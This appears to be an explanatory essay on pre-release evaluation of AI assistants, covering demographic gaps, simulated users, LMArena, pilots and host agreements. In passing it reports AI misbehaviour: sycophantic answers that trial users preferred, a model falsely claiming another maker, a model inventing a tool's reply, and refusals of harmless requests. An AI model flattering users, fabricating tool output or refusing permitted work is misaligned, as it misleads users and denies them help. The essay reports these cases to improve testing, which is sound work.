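A good average can hide poor results for some people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to act as customers of an imaginary online shop, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The tasks came from τ-bench, a test of customer service. The assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the older African American Vernacular English group had only 22 people. Differences between young adults in the four countries were small enough to be due to chance.

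A developer can look for similar gaps in preferences. People from each group compare its model's answers with another model's, without knowing which is which, and the developer calculates a win rate for each group. Suppose the model wins 62% of comparisons in one group and 51% in another. If 400 people in each group made one comparison apiece, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so the 11-point gap is probably real. With 100 people in each group, the margin is about 14 points, and the same gap is weak evidence of a real difference. A developer that checks 20 groups should expect about one false alarm, so it should repeat any surprising result with new people.

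Languages need separate tests for the same reason. Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, the smaller Apertus model's automatic scores for translating English into Hungarian, Hindi and Thai rose slightly, while its score for Serbian in Cyrillic script fell from 54.9 to 8.2. An average over dozens of languages would barely have changed. The Apertus team's testers also found by hand that the model sometimes claimed to come from another company, especially in languages with little training data. Native speakers can find faults like these in an afternoon. If a team can't recruit native speakers of a language, it shouldn't promise that its model works in that language.

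### People who had no part in training

The developer then needs a panel of people who didn't write its prompts, judge its training data or help draft its constitution. They should ask their own questions and talk to the model for several turns. If a deliberative panel wrote the principles, the developer should invite its members back too, but report their verdicts separately, since they have an interest in the principles succeeding.

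About 300 people are enough to detect a clear improvement. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a study of training methods, 283 participants talked to several assistants and compared them. The assistants' win rates had margins of error of about four percentage points, so a panel of that size could distinguish a 58% win rate from 50%, but not 52% from 50%.

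The panel is still needed even with automatic checks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people act as customers in τ-bench and asked them afterwards how it went. A conversation passes the test's automatic check only if the assistant left the shop's or airline's records in exactly the right state. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. An AI judge, GPT-5.1, rated the experience far too highly, and overrated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

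Panel members can still mistake a pleasant but wrong answer for a good one, as OpenAI's trial users apparently did before the GPT-4o update. The developer can reduce this risk by giving members the relevant facts after they vote and asking whether they would change their vote.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the developer runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous answers. If dangerous answers occur at a rate p and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding none is

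(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. For other test sizes, a good approximation is

highest plausible rate = 3 / number of conversations.

At a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 dangerous answers. To lower the limit to one a day, the developer would need 3 million test conversations without a failure. If it finds a single failure in its 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.16%, or 1,600 a day.

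The calculation is optimistic in several ways. If the grader notices only 80% of dangerous answers, the 3,000 conversations count as only 2,400, and the limit is 0.125%. If the developer made the conversations by rewording 300 basic scenarios ten times each, the limit could be closer to 1%. If the conversations are split equally among ten languages, the limit for any one language is 1%.

The most serious problem is that the result applies only to conversations like those in the test. If 2% of real conversations are with distressed people who write late at night, and the model answers 5% of those dangerously, it fails in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of all conversations, which again means 1,000 failures a day. A test that includes no such conversations would find none of these failures, even if it covered 3 million conversations. A developer without users can't rule this out, because it doesn't know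 what real use will look like.

Companies with traffic can partly solve this by giving a new model real requests from the old one's users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested this method on several GPT-5 models. The researchers made the forecast for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcome. It was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose real rate shifted by at least half, but for only 3 of the 9 more stable types. A developer without users could try the same with requests from WildChat, but it would be predicting how its model would behave with people who used somebody else's chatbot a few years ago.

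### Simulated users

A developer can also have an AI model play the user. The usual method is to tell an ordinary assistant to act as, say, a customer with a late parcel, then let it talk to the model under test. This takes minutes to set up, but the simulated user tends to be more polite than a real one. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, playing the user, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for real people, and almost never wrote a short message.

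Microsoft trained UserLM-8b on real users' messages instead. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, took about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each user wanted. They then trained a small Llama model to predict each user message, and when the user would stop, from this summary and the conversation so far, so a conversation with three user messages provided four training examples. They started from a model trained only to predict text, because models already trained as assistants were worse at learning to write like users.

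UserLM was much better than GPT-4o at staying in the user's role. In one test, the simulated user asked a quiz question and the assistant said it didn't know the answer. GPT-4o then tried to answer its own question 61% of the time, while UserLM did so 6% of the time. A GPT-4o assistant also solved 74.6% of maths and coding tasks when another GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. The lower figure may be more realistic, but the team didn't repeat these tasks with people, and UserLM made some of them harder by adding requirements. Microsoft designed and tested UserLM only in English and advises against commercial use without further testing.

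Simulated customers have mostly compared poorly with real people. Zhou and colleagues tried 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks as their human customers. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained. The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, results and ratings matched people's. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0 and UserLM-8b scored 62.0. The assistant succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the simulator's trouble following complex instructions rather than to more realistic behaviour. Telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave made some of its habits more lifelike but lowered its overall score.

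Simulators also represent some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues sorted their tasks by how often the assistant succeeded with simulated users, then compared those rates with the results for real people. The average difference was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Part of this error comes from the sorting, which relied on only five simulated attempts per task, but that doesn't explain why the error was so much larger for one group. Changing the model that simulated the user also changed the assistant's success rate by up to nine points. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites separate evidence that simulated customers understate the differences between groups.

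Other results are more encouraging. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulators given profiles of real users rated assistants much as people did on maths tutoring and document writing, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators shown one real and one simulated conversation picked the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, whereas they spotted ordinary assistants more than 98% of the time. But a simulator can write convincingly and still ask for the wrong things. It can also rank two assistants correctly while giving a wrong estimate of how often both fail.

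Simulated users can also help with training. Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant by having each one talk to a different simulator while AI judges scored the conversations. In a study with 283 people, the copy trained with an assistant playing the user beat the original only 51% of the time, while the copy trained with a simulator that had learned from WildChat users beat it 58% of the time. On a separate automatic test, the more realistic WildChat simulator gave the biggest advantage in creative writing and no clear advantage in maths or coding. The copy trained with the role-playing assistant also did much worse when it met a simulator it hadn't trained with, a warning sign that any team can check for without recruiting people.

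Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to simulating users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0, which produces 100 usable conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real conversations were still clearly more natural. Simulation exposes no new users' data, though the simulator may have been trained on data from people who never expected a machine to imitate them. The simulator is also a less independent test if the same company made the assistant.

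Simulators are good for finding faults quickly and comparing versions of a model. They are a poor basis for estimating how often real users will run into a fault, and they can't reveal a use nobody has thought of, because the developer chooses the simulated user's goals.

### Public comparison sites

LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, ranks models by its visitors' votes. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names and ask for some of the conversations and votes involving their own models. This gives a team without users a quick way to get real people's questions and reactions.

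Many voters are hobbyists, and the developer doesn't learn their age, background or reason for asking, so it can't use the votes to check whether its model serves some groups badly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a developer that trained for a high ranking could also make its model more sycophantic.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured large companies. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In the paper's experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training roughly doubled its win rate on a test with similar questions. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which sells competing models.

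Testing many versions of a model and publishing the best score can make luck look like progress. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena replied that any developer could test models before release, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. It said it published scores only for the versions that companies released, and it disputed the paper's simulations and some of its figures. Publishing only the released version's score reduces the effect of luck if the site collects enough new votes after the company chooses which version to release. But it doesn't remove the advantage of trying 27 versions and releasing the one that Arena voters like best, which a small developer can't easily match.

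The Arena needs time to collect enough votes, and its visitors' questions may become public. It also isn't fully independent, because it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. A cheaper option is WildBench, a set of 1,024 real tasks with a checklist for each. Suh and colleagues note that its results closely track the Arena's ratings (r² = 0.94), so a small team can get a rough idea of how its model would rank without submitting anything. WildBench may therefore also reflect some of the Arena voters' tastes.

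### Pilots and donated conversations

In a limited pilot, a few organisations use the model for real work before its public release. A month before releasing Apertus 1.5, its developers gave the models to 15 organisations, where about 50 engineers and other experts tried them. One company, OnPrem.ai, discovered a faulty setting that internal tests had missed. It let the larger model request information from another program and then make up the reply.

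The Apertus pilot mainly tested whether the software worked, so it revealed little about whether people liked the model's advice. To learn that, a developer has to include the people who will use the model, such as benefits clerks or nurses, and ask them a few weeks later what happened. It should also find out which part of the system caused each failure. Swissinfo reported that Liip's Apertus search tool gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because the search software hadn't found the latest source.

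This kind of pilot takes months. Staff may type clients' personal details into the model, so the contract must specify who can read the conversations and when they will be deleted. The organisations that volunteer are usually keen on the project and may judge it leniently. A developer should invite at least one sceptical organisation and let every participant publish its findings.

Conversations that people agree to share can fill different gaps. A developer can offer a free chatbot in exchange for permission to study what people type, as Ai2 did for about a year to build WildChat. It can also pay people for their histories with existing chatbots, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did, which gives it records of months of real use before it has a model to offer.

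Donated histories often contain details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to share them. A developer can reduce this privacy risk by letting donors remove conversations before sending them, and by using the rest only to estimate the mix of requests and write new tests. It can then delete the originals, whereas removing their details from a model trained on them would be much harder. Because donation is voluntary, people with the most to hide probably won't take part.

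### Organisations that host the model

A developer that only publishes weights can make an agreement with an organisation that serves the model to the public. Public AI is the official international host of Apertus and offers a version that anyone can use without logging in, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

The agreement could let the developer learn from the host's traffic without reading it. The host could count conversations by subject and language and pass on only the totals, leaving out any group with fewer than 100 people. It could also test a new version of the model on a sample of recent requests, using its own computers, and return only the failure rates. Users who want to share a bad answer could press a button that sends that one conversation to the developer. People should be able to use the service without agreeing to any of this.

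An agreement with a host may take months to negotiate, and it can compromise both sides' independence. A host that wants more visitors has some reason to ask for a more flattering model, and a developer that depends on one host will find it hard to refuse. Using several hosts reduces that dependence, but their users may be getting slightly different systems. The Apertus team compared the speed of its larger model at five outside providers, but had trouble comparing the quality of the answers because several providers didn't offer the access most of its tests needed.

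### What has to wait for release

User reports remain important after this testing. People who used the first Apertus models complained that long conversations broke down, especially when they switched languages. The developers had never measured this, so they added an automatic check for repetitive text to their tests. They now also ask people to accept a usage policy before downloading the weights, which lets them send updates to those who run the model.

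A developer that runs its own service can release a model to a small share of the public first and go back to the old version if something goes wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A developer that publishes weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so it has more reason to let a host try the model first and to set stricter pass marks on tests for faults that could seriously hurt someone.

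| Gap | Cheapest test | Best substitute for traffic | Does closing it require release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | XSTest, plus prompts from the developer's own field | Complaints from a pilot | No, for known types of request |
| Giving in to users who are wrong | 1,000 correct answers with 11 objections, plus quarrels told from both sides | Conversations with a fresh panel | No for facts, partly for personal advice |
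| Serving some groups or languages badly | Blind comparisons by about 400 people per group | A pilot with organisations that serve them | Partly, because some people never join tests |
| Not knowing the mix of requests | Comparison with published usage figures | Donated histories or a host's totals | Yes, for the exact mix |
| Not knowing whether advice worked | Expert review of a sample | A pilot that asks again weeks later | Mostly |
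| Effects of months of use | Long scripted conversations | Donated histories | Yes, for effects on the model's own users |
| Rare failures | 3,000 conversations on the riskiest subjects | Simulated users, to search for faults | Yes, for rates far below 0.1% |
| Uses nobody expected | Open-ended sessions with outsiders | User reports from a host | Yes |
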